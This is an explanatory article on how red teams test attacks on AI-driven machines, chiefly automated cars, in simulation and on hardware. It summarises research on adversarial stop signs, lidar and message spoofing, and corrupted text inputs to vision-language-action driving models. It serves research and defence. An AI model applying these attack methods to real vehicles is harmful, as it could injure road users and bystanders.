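# Simulation and hardware in red-team research on cyber-physical AI systems

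## What a red team tests in a machine run by AI

A cyber-physical AI system is a machine, such as an automated car, drone or robot arm, in which learned software reads sensors and drives physical actuators. With permission, security researchers attack these machines to find out how they fail and what harm follows. A successful attack on a moving machine can injure someone or wreck the machine, so researchers do much of this work in simulation and only part of it on real hardware. Automated driving is the standard example, and its vocabulary applies to the other machines with little change.

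### From a stop sign to the brakes

When an automated car approaches a stop sign, its camera delivers a stream of frames. A detector, which is a trained neural network, marks the objects it recognises in each frame, in this case the sign. A tracker joins the detections from successive frames into one record of the sign, called a track, and keeps it for a while if the detector misses the sign in a few frames. Localisation software works out where the car is, and prediction software estimates where other road users are heading. A planner uses all of this to compute a trajectory that ends at the stop line. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the car slows down.

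*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, describes this modular layout as the one that industry predominantly used. The modules run on top of middleware, communication software that carries data between them and schedules their work. Most introductions to automated vehicles show only a sense-plan-act cycle and omit the middleware. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes it because the simpler picture leaves out parts that an attacker can reach.

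Other cars use an end-to-end design, which replaces part or all of this chain of modules with one learned model that maps sensor data to driving decisions. The 2022 survey's description of end-to-end driving as fit only for demonstrations is out of date. Researchers now attack end-to-end systems in their own right, including vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with text and can produce written reasoning along with a trajectory.

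In either design, the car's motion affects what its sensors receive. At 25 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres between frames from a camera that records ten per second. If it brakes, it travels less, and the sign grows more slowly from one image to the next. A test is closed loop when the system's actions change what its sensors receive next. In an open-loop test, the software processes a fixed sequence of inputs that its outputs can't change.

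### Adversaries, routes and access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms describes a *red team* as a group authorized to emulate an adversary. The group improves security by demonstrating the impact of successful attacks and by showing what works for the defenders. For a machine that moves, demonstrating impact means showing a consequence, such as a car driving over the stop line, as well as a weakness in the detector, such as misread camera frames. The system under test is the complete machine or software stack that the red team attacks.

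A red team defines a threat model before it attacks. NIST's *threat modeling* entry covers any risk assessment that models both the attacking and the defending side, but in research on AI systems the term usually means a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by whether the attacker wants to make the system's outputs wrong (integrity), make them late or absent (availability), or extract information (privacy). Work on automated driving has concentrated on integrity. Of the attacks in the 2022 survey, 96.3% targeted integrity and none targeted availability.

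The route by which the attacker reaches the system is the attack vector, and there are three kinds.

- Altered surroundings: the attacker changes something in the world, such as the surface of the stop sign, and leaves the car alone.
- Interference with sensors: the attacker sends a signal to a sensor so that its measurements are false.
- Access to software or networks: the attacker gets into the driving software, its training process or the channels that supply it with data.

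Curran and colleagues call the first kind indirect and the second direct. Shen and colleagues found altered surroundings in 63.0% of the attacks they surveyed, sensor interference in 27.8% and software access in 11.1% (a few attacks combined more than one kind). They found no work on the communication channels specific to automated driving.

Newer work has begun to fill that gap. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes 76 configurable attack profiles and a simulator for cars that exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment. When a car reacts to a false message, its movement changes, and its later messages report the changed movement. In one recorded sequence, a car that had reacted to an attacked message then influenced a second car through a message that nobody had tampered with, so a test of only the first car's message handling would have missed the effect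 on the second.

How much the attacker knows is separate from the route of attack. NIST defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the learning system, including its training data, architecture and defences. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters. Someone who alters a stop sign may therefore have white-box knowledge of a car's detector without any connection to the car.

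White-box tests measure how well a system withstands the worst case, so a high success rate in one is evidence of what is possible but much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do. Two thirds of the attacks in the 2022 survey were white-box. Only 9.3% were black-box, the kind NIST considers most practical.

### Why an error need not become an accident

A car may still stop at a stop sign even if an attack makes its detector miss the sign. The miss may happen while the sign is still too far away to require braking, and the detector may find the sign again in time. The tracker may also keep a track that it built from earlier frames, which defeated most of the stop-sign attacks that Shen and colleagues reran in a simulator. They also cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that an attack on the detector alone can succeed in up to 98% of cases and still not affect the tracker's result.

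Red teams therefore run two kinds of test. A component-level test examines one part alone, such as the object detector, and measures how that part performs, for example by the share of frames in which it missed the sign. A system-level test runs the whole stack in closed loop and judges the attack by what the machine does, such as whether the car stopped and how far past the line. In the 2022 survey, 90.5% of the work included component-level tests, but only 25.4% included system-level tests. By contrast, every attack paper in an earlier survey of drone security tested the whole system. Two years after the 2022 survey, Curran and colleagues still complained that papers on sensor attacks rarely establish whether the car does anything dangerous.

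*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a related result, in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on a full driving pipeline, and concludes that researchers need closed-loop tests on hardware. The result supports closed-loop testing but doesn't by itself show that the tests must run on hardware, because a simulator can also run tracking, planning and control in closed loop. Hardware is necessary when the outcome depends on something the simulator leaves out or gets wrong.

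*AD$^2$* (2026), a study of black-box attacks on end-to-end driving systems, points out that the loop can also make a small error cascade, because each output affects later inputs. An end-to-end model may have no separate tracker to absorb the error. The open-loop test for such a system is done at the model level and measures how far an attack shifts the predicted trajectory on fixed inputs.

That shift is a poor guide to danger. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text inputs of vision-language-action driving models and compared closed-loop runs with and without the corruption. The attacked cars often left their normal course, and some of these deviations led to new collisions, off-road driving or wrong-lane driving. The effect varied by model and by kind of incident. Some deviations hid one failure while causing or moving another, so fewer incidents of one kind did not mean that the attack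 had made the car safer. Component-level success can therefore overstate or understate an attack's effect, and closed-loop tests are needed to tell which.

### From recorded data to the open road

Researchers can run these tests in settings that differ mainly in how much of the machine and its environment is physically present.

In a test with recorded data, the driving software processes stored camera frames, such as frames of a stop sign. The frames are real, but the test is open loop because braking cannot change the next frame. In model-in-the-loop testing, the driving logic and the environment are both computational models. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual driving software in a simulated world, for example in the widely used open-source driving simulator CARLA.

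Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a physical device, typically the control computer, to a simulation that supplies its inputs. In *FaultGene* (2026), a workstation runs the CARLA simulator and streams three or six simulated camera views over Ethernet to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for embedded AI. The Jetson runs the driving software, processing images ten times a second and returning control commands a hundred times a second, which the simulator uses to move the virtual car. The real computer's delays and limits can therefore affect the outcome, but the camera, tyres and road are still simulated.

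In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical vehicle drives while part or all of its surroundings are virtual. *MetAdv* (2025), an adversarial testing platform built on CARLA, supports this as well as software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests. Scaled vehicles such as DonkeyCar and F1TENTH are small cars with real sensors, computers and motors. They make closed-loop physical tests cheap, but success on a model car does not prove that a full-size car would behave the same way. Closed-track tests use a full-size vehicle on a track closed to the public. Field tests take place where the machine normally works, which for a car is the public road.

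Every test setting has drawbacks. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) compares several settings on realistic sensing, real physics, closed loop, safety and convenience. Recorded data lacks a closed loop and real physics. Simulation is safe, convenient and closed-loop, but it lacks realistic sensing and real physics. Road tests have a closed loop, realistic sensing and real physics, but they are expensive and put other people at risk. A test track is somewhat safer but is still expensive to set up and offers little variety of surroundings.

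Fidelity is how accurately a simulation reproduces chosen properties of the real system, so a simulator can have high fidelity for braking and low fidelity for camera glare. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real test.

### Six parts of a test

The names of the settings are convenient but leave out too much. A "vehicle-in-the-loop" test includes a vehicle, but its camera may have recorded a real street or received computer graphics. The word "physical" can also mislead. *MetAdv* includes ten "physical adversarial attacks", meaning attacks on the appearance of objects, and produces their camouflage patterns with a renderer. In the stricter sense, a hardware test physically runs the real machine, or the part of it that matters to the claim.

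Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty when they mapped 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They addressed it by describing six parts of each experiment separately. A part can be real, simulated or missing from the set-up. It is "mixed" if the same run combines real and simulated elements, and "both" if the researchers carried out separate real and simulated runs. A standalone model outside a general simulation platform is "pseudo-real" if it derives from real observations or measurements, and "pseudo-sim" if it does not.

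Sim-on-Wheels ran a small electric car on a closed track, with a safety driver at the wheel, and inserted virtual pedestrians and obstacles into the live camera images before the driving software received them.

| Part | What it covers | In Sim-on-Wheels | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road and environmental conditions | Real track and weather, with virtual obstacles in some runs | Mixed |
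| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | Virtual figures, some from 3D scans and some by artists | Pseudo-real or pseudo-sim |
| Perception | Sensing, and what the driving software receives | Live camera images with virtual figures inserted | Mixed |
| Localisation | Estimate of the car's own position | Live satellite and inertial positioning | Real |
| Actuation | Steering, braking, throttle, vehicle dynamics | The car's own brakes, tyres and motor | Real |
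| Control computer | Computer and driving software | Computer on board the car | Real |

As the table helps show, the experiment can support a claim about stopping distance because real tyres brake on a real surface, including in a skid that a simulator might not model. It provides much weaker evidence about how a camera records a tampered sign. The software adds virtual objects after the camera has captured the image, so the lens and image sensor play no part in recording them.

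AD-VILS, another vehicle-in-the-loop platform in the mapping study, also has real actuation, localisation and a real control computer, but it simulates everything the driving software perceives. The two platforms share a label but differ in perception, which most attacks on automated cars target. Lambertenghi and colleagues also apply "real" to recorded data, so the word alone does not mean that a physical vehicle took part, which they note separately.

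Researchers combine single tests into campaigns and evaluation programmes. Here, a campaign is a time-limited, adaptive series of attacks by one red team on a particular system, directed at an adversary's goal. An evaluation programme is a standing set of fixed tests and metrics that researchers apply alike to many systems, attacks or defences to compare the results. Either may use a testbed, a standing installation for many experiments, which can be physical, simulated or mixed. In NIST's *red team exercise* entry, which describes a "simulated adversarial attempt" under real-world conditions, "simulated" means staged and does not imply computer simulation.

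## How researchers choose between simulation and hardware

Researchers usually choose simulation. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) calls it the de facto approach to testing automated driving, because time, resources and law severely limit physical tests. Simulation can still be the wrong choice for a particular claim, and researchers can check whether it is by working through four steps, shown here for an altered stop sign.

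1. State the claim so that a test could prove it wrong. "Stop-sign detectors are vulnerable" is too vague. "This altered sign makes this car cross the stop line at 25 mph in daylight" is specific enough to fail.
2. Name the physical effects on which the claim depends. Here they include how the sign looks to the camera from each distance, how long the tracker keeps the sign after the detector loses it, and how quickly the car can brake.
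3. Estimate what a successful attack would damage and how many runs the claim needs.
4. Pick the cheapest setting that reproduces the relevant effects well enough to refute the claim.

Recorded camera frames require the fewest resources, and researchers can use them to refute the claim that the detector misses the sign. Refuting the claim that the car crosses the line requires a closed-loop test, which can be run in a simulator if its images of the sign are close enough to what the camera would record. If the claim concerns glare on one model of camera at sunset, and the simulator does not model that glare, researchers need at least the camera itself, pointed at a real sign.

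### Accuracy first, then cost

Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, turned this kind of choice into a formal method for automated vehicles. They begin with the available test benches and list the elements that each one offers, for instance a simple and a complex model of how the vehicle moves. They discard benches that can't operate the system under test. Each remaining element has a validity domain, the range of conditions in which it is accurate enough for the purpose, and they compare that range with the conditions that the planned test is likely to enter. They combine the elements that pass into complete configurations and choose the one with the lowest cost $K$:

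$$K = \sum_{e}\sum_{c} a_c K_{e,c}, \qquad \sum_{c} a_c = 1$$

Here $K_{e,c}$ is the cost of element $e$ on criterion $c$, such as time or money, and $a_c$ is the weight of that criterion. The formula leaves out accuracy because costs are compared only among configurations that reproduce the effect under test accurately enough.

The method includes another check after the run, because nobody can fully predict what an automated car will do. In one example, the tester expects the car to brake behind another vehicle, so they pick a simple model of vehicle motion. The car changes lanes abruptly instead, and its sideways acceleration may exceed what the model can represent. Attacks probably make such surprises more common, since they are meant to make the car behave abnormally.

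The method's weak point is the validity domain. Steimle and colleagues concede that researchers could measure it for only some kinds of model, including parts of vehicle dynamics, and not yet for sensor models. Applied strictly, the method would have ruled out most elements in 2021 because there was no objective evidence of their accuracy, so experts had to use their judgement. Five years later, Lambertenghi and colleagues were still calling for research into which differences between simulation and reality change a test's verdict.

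Simulators also differ in accuracy and in the resources they need. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested two driving systems, each in a detailed simulator and a simple one. The simple simulators used cruder models of motion or sensing, and for one of the systems, the simple simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles. The detailed and simple simulators agreed on whether the test ended in failure for 78.5% of scenarios with one driving system and 62.3% with the other.

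The simple simulator's speed did not make up for its lower accuracy. In an emergency-braking scenario, a three-hour search in the simple simulator averaged 663 tests and found 17 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. A search of the same length in the detailed simulator ran 360 tests and found 76 failures. In a scenario where another car cut in, the simple simulator found no confirmed failures in about 600 tests per search.

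Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict where the two simulators would agree, and ran only the doubtful scenarios in the detailed one. In the braking scenario, this raised the average to 247 failures per search. But the classifier made mistakes. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the braking cases and 16% of the cases for the second driving system failed in the detailed one. The method is therefore useful for finding many failures quickly, but it cannot support a claim that no failures exist. All of these failures were also simulated, and the experiment did not measure how many would occur on a real car.

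### Six criteria and the case for a hybrid

In their 2022 survey of attacks on automated driving, Shen and colleagues compared real vehicles with simulation on six criteria.

| Criterion | Rated higher | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Real vehicle | The vehicle, sensors and physical surroundings all take part |
| Affordability | Simulation | A research vehicle can cost $250,000, and the group also needs a test site |
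| Safety | Simulation | A simulated crash injures nobody |
| Flexibility | Simulation | Researchers can change the scenario and install an attack easily |
| Efficiency | Simulation | Each round of testing takes much less time |
| Reproducibility | Simulation | Researchers can set up the same scenario again |

The $250,000 they cite is an example for a full-size automated vehicle and excludes the engineering work. A consumer car, a scaled vehicle or a small drone costs far less. Simulation also takes work, because researchers must adapt the simulator before it can represent an attack.

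Simulation is ahead on five of the six criteria, but that count overstates its advantage because affordability, flexibility and efficiency overlap. All three affect how many tests a group can run. Fidelity affects whether the tests are relevant to the claim at all, and by the reasoning of Steimle and colleagues, researchers should require adequate fidelity before they compare platforms on the other criteria.

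Shen and colleagues proposed a simulation-centred hybrid, a more moderate conclusion than the count suggests. Researchers would run most tests in simulation and use real vehicles to improve the simulator, for example by calibrating its sensor models, and to run the occasional test that is easy to set up and keep safe. The team built its evaluation platform, PASS, on this plan and gave three arguments for accepting the lower fidelity of simulation.

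One argument for simulation is that attack results in a current simulator already correlate strongly with physical results. The evidence is a single stop-sign attack tested on 20 physical drives, with an average correlation of 0.75. This supports using simulation for altered signs and perhaps for other altered surfaces. But the comparison covered only the detector's output, not whether the car stopped, and it did not include attacks on sensors or software.

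They also expected simulators to keep improving, because the whole industry needs better ones. In 76% of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, researchers tried to reduce the reality gap. But later improvements to a simulator don't make results already obtained with it more accurate. The industry's needs may also differ from a red team's, since a carmaker has more reason to model rain on a lens than a laser pointed at it.

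Finally, Shen and colleagues regarded the simulator as one more environment, and argued that a practical attack or defence should survive a change of environment anyway. This argument has some merit, because an altered sign has to work from several distances and in changing light, and one that fails as soon as the rendering changes is probably fragile on the street as well. Some attacks do survive the change. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) studied attacks on localisation by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It reports highly consistent effects on recorded data, in the Autoware driving software and in a physical set-up. The study also warns manufacturers not to rely solely on simulation, which is sensible advice, although the agreement across all three settings does little to support it.

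The argument fails when the simulator leaves out the physics that an attack uses. Two streets differ in light and layout, but a camera works the same way on both. Some attacks in the 2022 survey exploit lens flare or the way a camera reads out an image line by line. In a simulator that models neither effect, these attacks always fail, even if they work on a real camera. Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term false confidence for cases where a simulation misses a failure that would happen in reality. The opposite error, a false alarm, could occur if an attack exploited a quirk of the renderer that no real camera has.

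An attacker doesn't need an attack that works everywhere. One that works only on a particular model of car, at one junction, at sunset could still kill someone. If an attack also works in a new environment, that is evidence that it works broadly, not that it is dangerous.

The hybrid is still a good plan, mainly because researchers can measure an attack's effect on a real sensor once and then add it to simulated data in as many scenarios as they like. The three arguments leave this out. Shen and colleagues found several sensor-attack papers that work roughly this way, for example by modelling the blur in a camera image or the number of false points in a lidar scan. Physical experiments supported some of these models and gave the simulated attacks their fidelity. Other models relied on earlier literature.

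### When success is the accident

An accident during a red-team test may mean that the attack worked, whereas in most engineering tests it means that the test went wrong.

The first consideration is possible harm to people. The Sim-on-Wheels researchers, Shen and colleagues (a different Shen from the survey's), point out that some real-world tests are unethical because they have a strong chance of hurting a participant, and that these are the situations in which evaluation matters most. On a public road, the people at risk haven't agreed to take part. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites the difficulty of reproducing rare or dangerous scenarios as a reason for using simulation. Another advantage in that study was that the simulator logged the car's exact position, speed and commands. The researchers used these records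 to judge the outcome, while the safety controllers had access only to what the sensors detected.

The cost of losing the machine is easier to estimate. A group with one $250,000 car can't afford to wreck it, whereas a group with a box of small drones can plan to lose a few. A single successful attack on an industrial plant might damage equipment that takes months to replace. Researchers can avoid that risk by connecting the real controller to a simulated process.

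The attacker's goal also affects what researchers can safely test on hardware. They can test an attack that makes a car cross a stop line on an empty closed track without damage, but if the attack is meant to make the car hit a pedestrian, they have to stop short of hitting a real person.

To avoid staging a real collision, researchers can define failure as a near miss. Sorokin and colleagues counted a cut-in scenario as a failure when the time to collision fell below half a second. The same definition works on a track with a dummy in place of a person. Researchers can also use a real car and simulate whatever it might hit, as in Sim-on-Wheels. A third option is to show on a track that the car fails to detect an altered object, then use a simulation to show what happens when a car fails to detect it. This is safe, but the conclusion depends on the failure being the same in both tests. If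 the detector loses an object for half a second on the track, that result gives little support to a simulation in which the car never detects the object.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose that an attack makes a car fail with an unknown probability $p$ in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. If researchers see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. The highest value that remains is

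$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper bound on the failure rate is 26% after ten clean runs and 5.8% after fifty. Getting it below 1% takes 299 clean runs.

A single failure, however, refutes the claim that the car always stops. A red team may therefore need only an afternoon on a track to show that an attack can work. Showing that a defence holds takes hundreds of clean runs, which gives researchers a much stronger reason to use simulation.

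However many runs there are, the bound applies only to conditions like those the researchers sampled, and an attacker will look for the worst conditions instead of sampling at random. The bound also applies only to the setting of the test, so 299 failure-free runs in simulation limit only the simulated car's failure rate. The runs also have to differ, because ten repeats of an identical simulation that always produces the same result count as one run.

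*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports about 19,000 simulated runs. The researchers completed about 50 valid runs for each of 200 conditions in which the car's perception was wrong in some way, and about 9,000 runs without any fault. They discarded and repeated any run in which the simulator crashed. If each run took 15 minutes on a test track, 19,000 runs would take 4,750 hours. Even then, 50 runs of one condition without a failure would only put an upper bound of just under 6% on its failure rate.

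#### An illustrative calculation

The stop-sign experiment by Shen and colleagues gives realistic numbers for a worked example. They tested three attacks on three versions of the driving software in 45 driving conditions, which combined five speeds, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. The ten repeats and the time per run on a track are assumptions made for this example.

- Number of runs: 45 conditions × 3 attacks × 3 software pipelines × 10 repeats = 4,050.
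- On a track, at 15 minutes per run including the reset: about 1,010 hours, or 127 working days of eight hours.
- On 20 parallel simulators, at one minute per run: just under three and a half hours.

One minute per run is a reasonable assumption, because the *SimFusion* experiments took about 480 hours to run more than 27,000 simulations, or roughly 64 seconds each. Their slowest combination of simulator and driving system averaged more than five minutes per test. At that rate, the 4,050 runs would still finish in 18 hours.

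The track estimate is too optimistic, because a track crew can't choose the weather or the position of the sun. A third of the runs need sunrise light. If that light lasts an hour, the crew can fit in four runs each morning, so the 1,350 sunrise runs take 338 mornings, and a third of those mornings have to be rainy. *AD$^2$* notes more generally that real-vehicle testing, besides being expensive, may not be able to cover every scenario.

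Ten repeats of each of the 405 combinations of condition, attack and software can show, at best, that each combination's failure rate is below 26%. Showing that every rate is below 1% would require 121,095 runs without a failure. Those runs would take about 100 hours on the same 20 simulators and around three and a half years on the track, running day and night.

Simulation is limited too, because researchers can't run every possible test. Steimle and colleagues cite a calculation in which one example set of scenarios produced $10^{31}$ possible test cases, which a reduction method cut to 120 million. They caution that such numbers depend on many assumptions. Still, 120 million one-minute runs on 20 simulators would take more than 11 years, so researchers have to search for important failures, as Sorokin and colleagues did.

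#### The miles that road testing would take

The same arithmetic applies to driving on public roads, with miles in place of runs. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. The benchmark was the 2013 US road fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Self-driving cars that caused no deaths would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

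The totals are large because deaths are rare per mile. Reported crashes were far more common, at 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. The hundred cars could drive that distance in a month. Kalra and Paddock chose a hundred cars for their example, a fleet larger than any they knew of in 2016. A thousand cars would finish the 275 million miles in about 15 months but would still need more than 50 years for the 11 billion. Developers may also need fresh evidence after they change the software.

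The calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 response posted to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher questions that assumption and describes reworking the problem with several colleagues. They asked how far driving raises the confidence that developers could justify beforehand, which they consider more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. Even so, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on that prior confidence.

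Red teams are in a similar position when they follow thousands of simulated runs with a few on hardware. The hardware runs are too few to establish a failure rate by themselves, and what they add depends on how trustworthy the simulation already was. Ordinary road miles help red teams very little, because hundreds of millions of miles may include no attacks.

### When hardware is quicker or the only option

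Simulation takes a long time to set up. Suppose a team needs 80 hours to build a scenario and adapt a simulator to its attack, but only 16 hours to prepare a track. With 15-minute runs on the track and 20 parallel simulators, the track is faster for up to about 250 runs. A team that needs only five runs to show that an attack can work has no reason to build a simulation first, if the test is safe.

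Hardware may be the only option for testing a closed commercial product, because a researcher who can buy a car or a drone may not be able to obtain its software to run in a simulator. An open-source system can stand in for the product, and a successful attack on it suggests what to try on the product. The attack may not work there, however, since the manufacturer may use a different detector, tracker or set of sensors. Testing the product itself covers these components and any undisclosed defences, but it may show only how the product behaves, not why.

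Another reason to use hardware is that simulators can omit physical effects, and not only in sensors. In Sim-on-Wheels, Shen and colleagues describe how very hard braking can break down tyre rubber, which then traps a film of water and loses contact with the road. A simulator may not include this effect. Its developers could add it, but they would have no clear way of knowing which effects to add next or when to stop. A test with a real tyre on a wet track includes such effects without anyone having to specify them. For a claim about stopping distance under extreme braking, a few real runs may therefore be better evidence than thousands of simulated ones.

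Timing faults are easy to overlook because a simulation can miss them even when it contains all the right software. Steimle and colleagues list the ability to run faster or slower than real time as an advantage of simulation. In such a simulation, the virtual car can wait for the driving software to finish its calculation. A real car keeps moving, so an attack that delays the software may have no effect in simulation but a serious one on the road.

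The simulator's time step also matters. In one part of their experiments, Sorokin and colleagues advanced the CARLA simulator in steps of 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 1.7 metres. Steps that long could hide a delay of 0.05 seconds. Linking several simulation models can also cause delays, which researchers might mistake for the effect of an attack.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is enough to test for timing faults without a real road, provided that the computer being tested carries a realistic load and the simulation runs in real time. Each run then takes as long as the events it represents, and a team needs 20 computers to run 20 tests at once.

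### Settings for eight kinds of test

The table applies the four steps to eight common kinds of test. Each choice assumes that the simulator represents the effects named in the claim. A team that can't show that it does should move the doubtful part of the test to hardware.

| Kind of test | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a detector misses an altered sign from many distances and angles | Recorded or rendered images | The claim concerns one component, and the car's movement doesn't affect it |
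| Whether the altered sign makes a car cross the stop line at many speeds and in many kinds of weather | Closed-loop simulation, then a few runs on a closed track | The test needs thousands of runs, and the track checks the sign's appearance to a real camera |
| Whether an attack makes a car hit a pedestrian | Simulation, then a real car with a virtual pedestrian if braking matters | A complete success would be the accident itself |
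| Whether a signal can corrupt a sensor's measurements | The real sensor on a bench, then its measured response in simulation | Simulators often omit the physics, but can repeat a measured effect cheaply |
| Whether an attack delays the control computer enough to matter | Hardware-in-the-loop | The delay depends on the real computer, while the road can remain virtual |
| Whether a closed commercial product has a weakness | The product itself, in a laboratory or on a closed track | Researchers can't load its software into a simulator |
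| Whether an attack makes a drone lose control | Simulation, then an inexpensive drone in an enclosed space | A crash is likely, but the team can replace the machine |
| Whether a defence keeps the failure rate below 1% | Simulation in bulk, with a smaller sample on hardware | Each condition needs at least 299 clean runs, and the sample tests whether the simulated result carries over |

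## How an attack is tested in simulation

To test an altered stop sign in closed loop, researchers need driving software to control a virtual car, a way to put the sign into the scene and a way to record what the car does. The PASS platform of Shen and colleagues divides this work among six modules.

| Module | What it does | In their stop-sign test |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Controls the car, either as a configurable chain of parts or as a complete system such as Apollo or Autoware | Detector, tracker, planner and controller, with a map in some versions |
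| Vehicle and world | Simulates the car, its sensors and its surroundings | A car on a straight urban road with a stop sign at a junction |
| Bridge | Carries sensor data one way and driving commands the other | Camera images and commands |
| Attack plug-in | Changes the scene, the sensor data or the software | An altered sign |
| Defence plug-in | Adds a protective check or replaces a vulnerable part | Not used |
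| Metrics | Collects measurements from the other modules | Missed frames, stops and line crossings |

### One pass through the loop

In this test, the detector, tracker and planner ran 20 times a second, and the controller ran 100 times a second. Each pass went roughly as follows.

1. The simulator renders a camera image from the car's current position, with the altered sign in view.
2. The bridge passes the image to the driving software.
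3. The detector finds the sign or misses it.
4. The tracker updates its record. It starts a track once the detector has found the sign in four frames, and deletes the track after 40 misses in a row, which take two seconds.
5. The planner compares the distance to the sign with the distance the car needs to brake. If it has a track of a sign within that distance, it slows the car. If the track disappears, it speeds up again.
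6. The controller carries out the plan, the bridge returns its commands, and the simulator moves the car.

The braking distance is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration. The planner used a gentle 3.4 m/s², which gives about 3 metres at 10 mph and 18 metres at 25 mph.

The attack plug-in can intervene at three points in this loop. To simulate altered surroundings, it loads an object into the virtual world, and the renderer then computes how the object looks from each distance. To simulate sensor interference, it changes the data as they cross the bridge. To simulate an attacker with access to the software, it adds or replaces a component, such as a detector tampered with during training.

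### What the simulated attacker may change

Researchers can program any change into a simulator, so they have to limit the simulated attacker to changes that a real one could make. If they deleted a stop sign from every frame, for example, the result would only show that a car doesn't stop when the sign is missing from its input.

If $x$ is the clean sensor data, the attacked data can be written as

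$$x' = T_\theta(x), \qquad \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $T$ is the kind of change, such as adding false points to a lidar scan, and $\theta$ is one version of it. The set $\Theta$ contains every version that the attacker could physically produce. For an altered sign, it might contain all printable patterns that fit on the sign's face. For an attack on satellite positioning, it contains the false positions that the attacker can make the receiver report.

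The result of the test depends heavily on $\Theta$. If researchers allow 200 false lidar points when real equipment can produce only 60, they may report a danger that doesn't exist. If they allow 20, they may miss a real one. Nothing in the simulation can reveal either mistake, so the limit has to come from measurements on a real sensor or from published ones. (The numbers of points here are invented for illustration.)

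Limiting how visible a change is doesn't ensure that an attacker could make it. *MetAdv* includes 23 digital attacks that add imperceptible changes to raw sensor data, but an attacker standing beside the road may be unable to change individual pixels inside a camera. Shen and colleagues excluded such attacks from their survey unless the researchers behind them had justified how someone could carry them out against a car.

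The measurements also have to match the situation in the simulation. Earlier researchers had filmed altered stop signs while moving straight towards them, and had turned the sign to imitate other viewing angles. Wang, Luo and colleagues objected in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) that cars don't drive straight at stop signs, which stand at the roadside. The team filmed along the direction of travel instead.

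### The 2022 stop-sign study

Shen and colleagues used PASS to test three published attacks that make detectors miss stop signs. Nobody had tested any of them on a complete driving system before. The 45 driving conditions combined five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three times of day (sunrise, noon and sunset) and three types of weather (sunny, cloudy and rainy). They ran each configuration ten times and averaged the results.

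The researchers first checked their reproductions of the attacks against the original results. Their version of ShapeShifter succeeded at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, against 11 in the original paper. Their version of Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) fooled the detector in 66.4% of frames, against 63.5% in the original. They couldn't reproduce the third attack, Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB), because its code wasn't public. Instead, they made the detector miss the sign at the rates the original paper reported for each distance and angle, so light and weather did not affect the SIB results.

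The component-level score in the table is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, over the 50 consecutive frames where the attack worked best.

| Attack | Detector | Component-level score | Cars that crossed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | Faster R-CNN | 97–100% | All at 10 mph in two of three software versions, none at 15–30 mph |
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 50–100% | None |
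| SIB | YOLOv3 | 47–100% | None |

ShapeShifter's score was almost perfect at every speed, but the attack worked only at 10 mph, which is slower than cars usually drive on roads with stop signs. RP2 and SIB both scored 100% at 10 mph but didn't make the car cross the line.

#### How the tracker kept the car safe

Shen and colleagues explain that the tracker was already tracking the sign by the time the attacks became effective, and that it would delete the track only after two seconds of uninterrupted missed detections.

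The car's speed determines how much road those two seconds cover. For the car to lose the track before it should begin to brake, the attack has to start hiding the sign at a distance of at least

$$D = 2v + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

with $v$ in metres per second. With the planner's deceleration, this comes to about 12 metres at 10 mph, 20 metres at 15 mph and 53 metres at 30 mph. At 10 mph, ShapeShifter had to hide the sign only at close range, where it was most effective.

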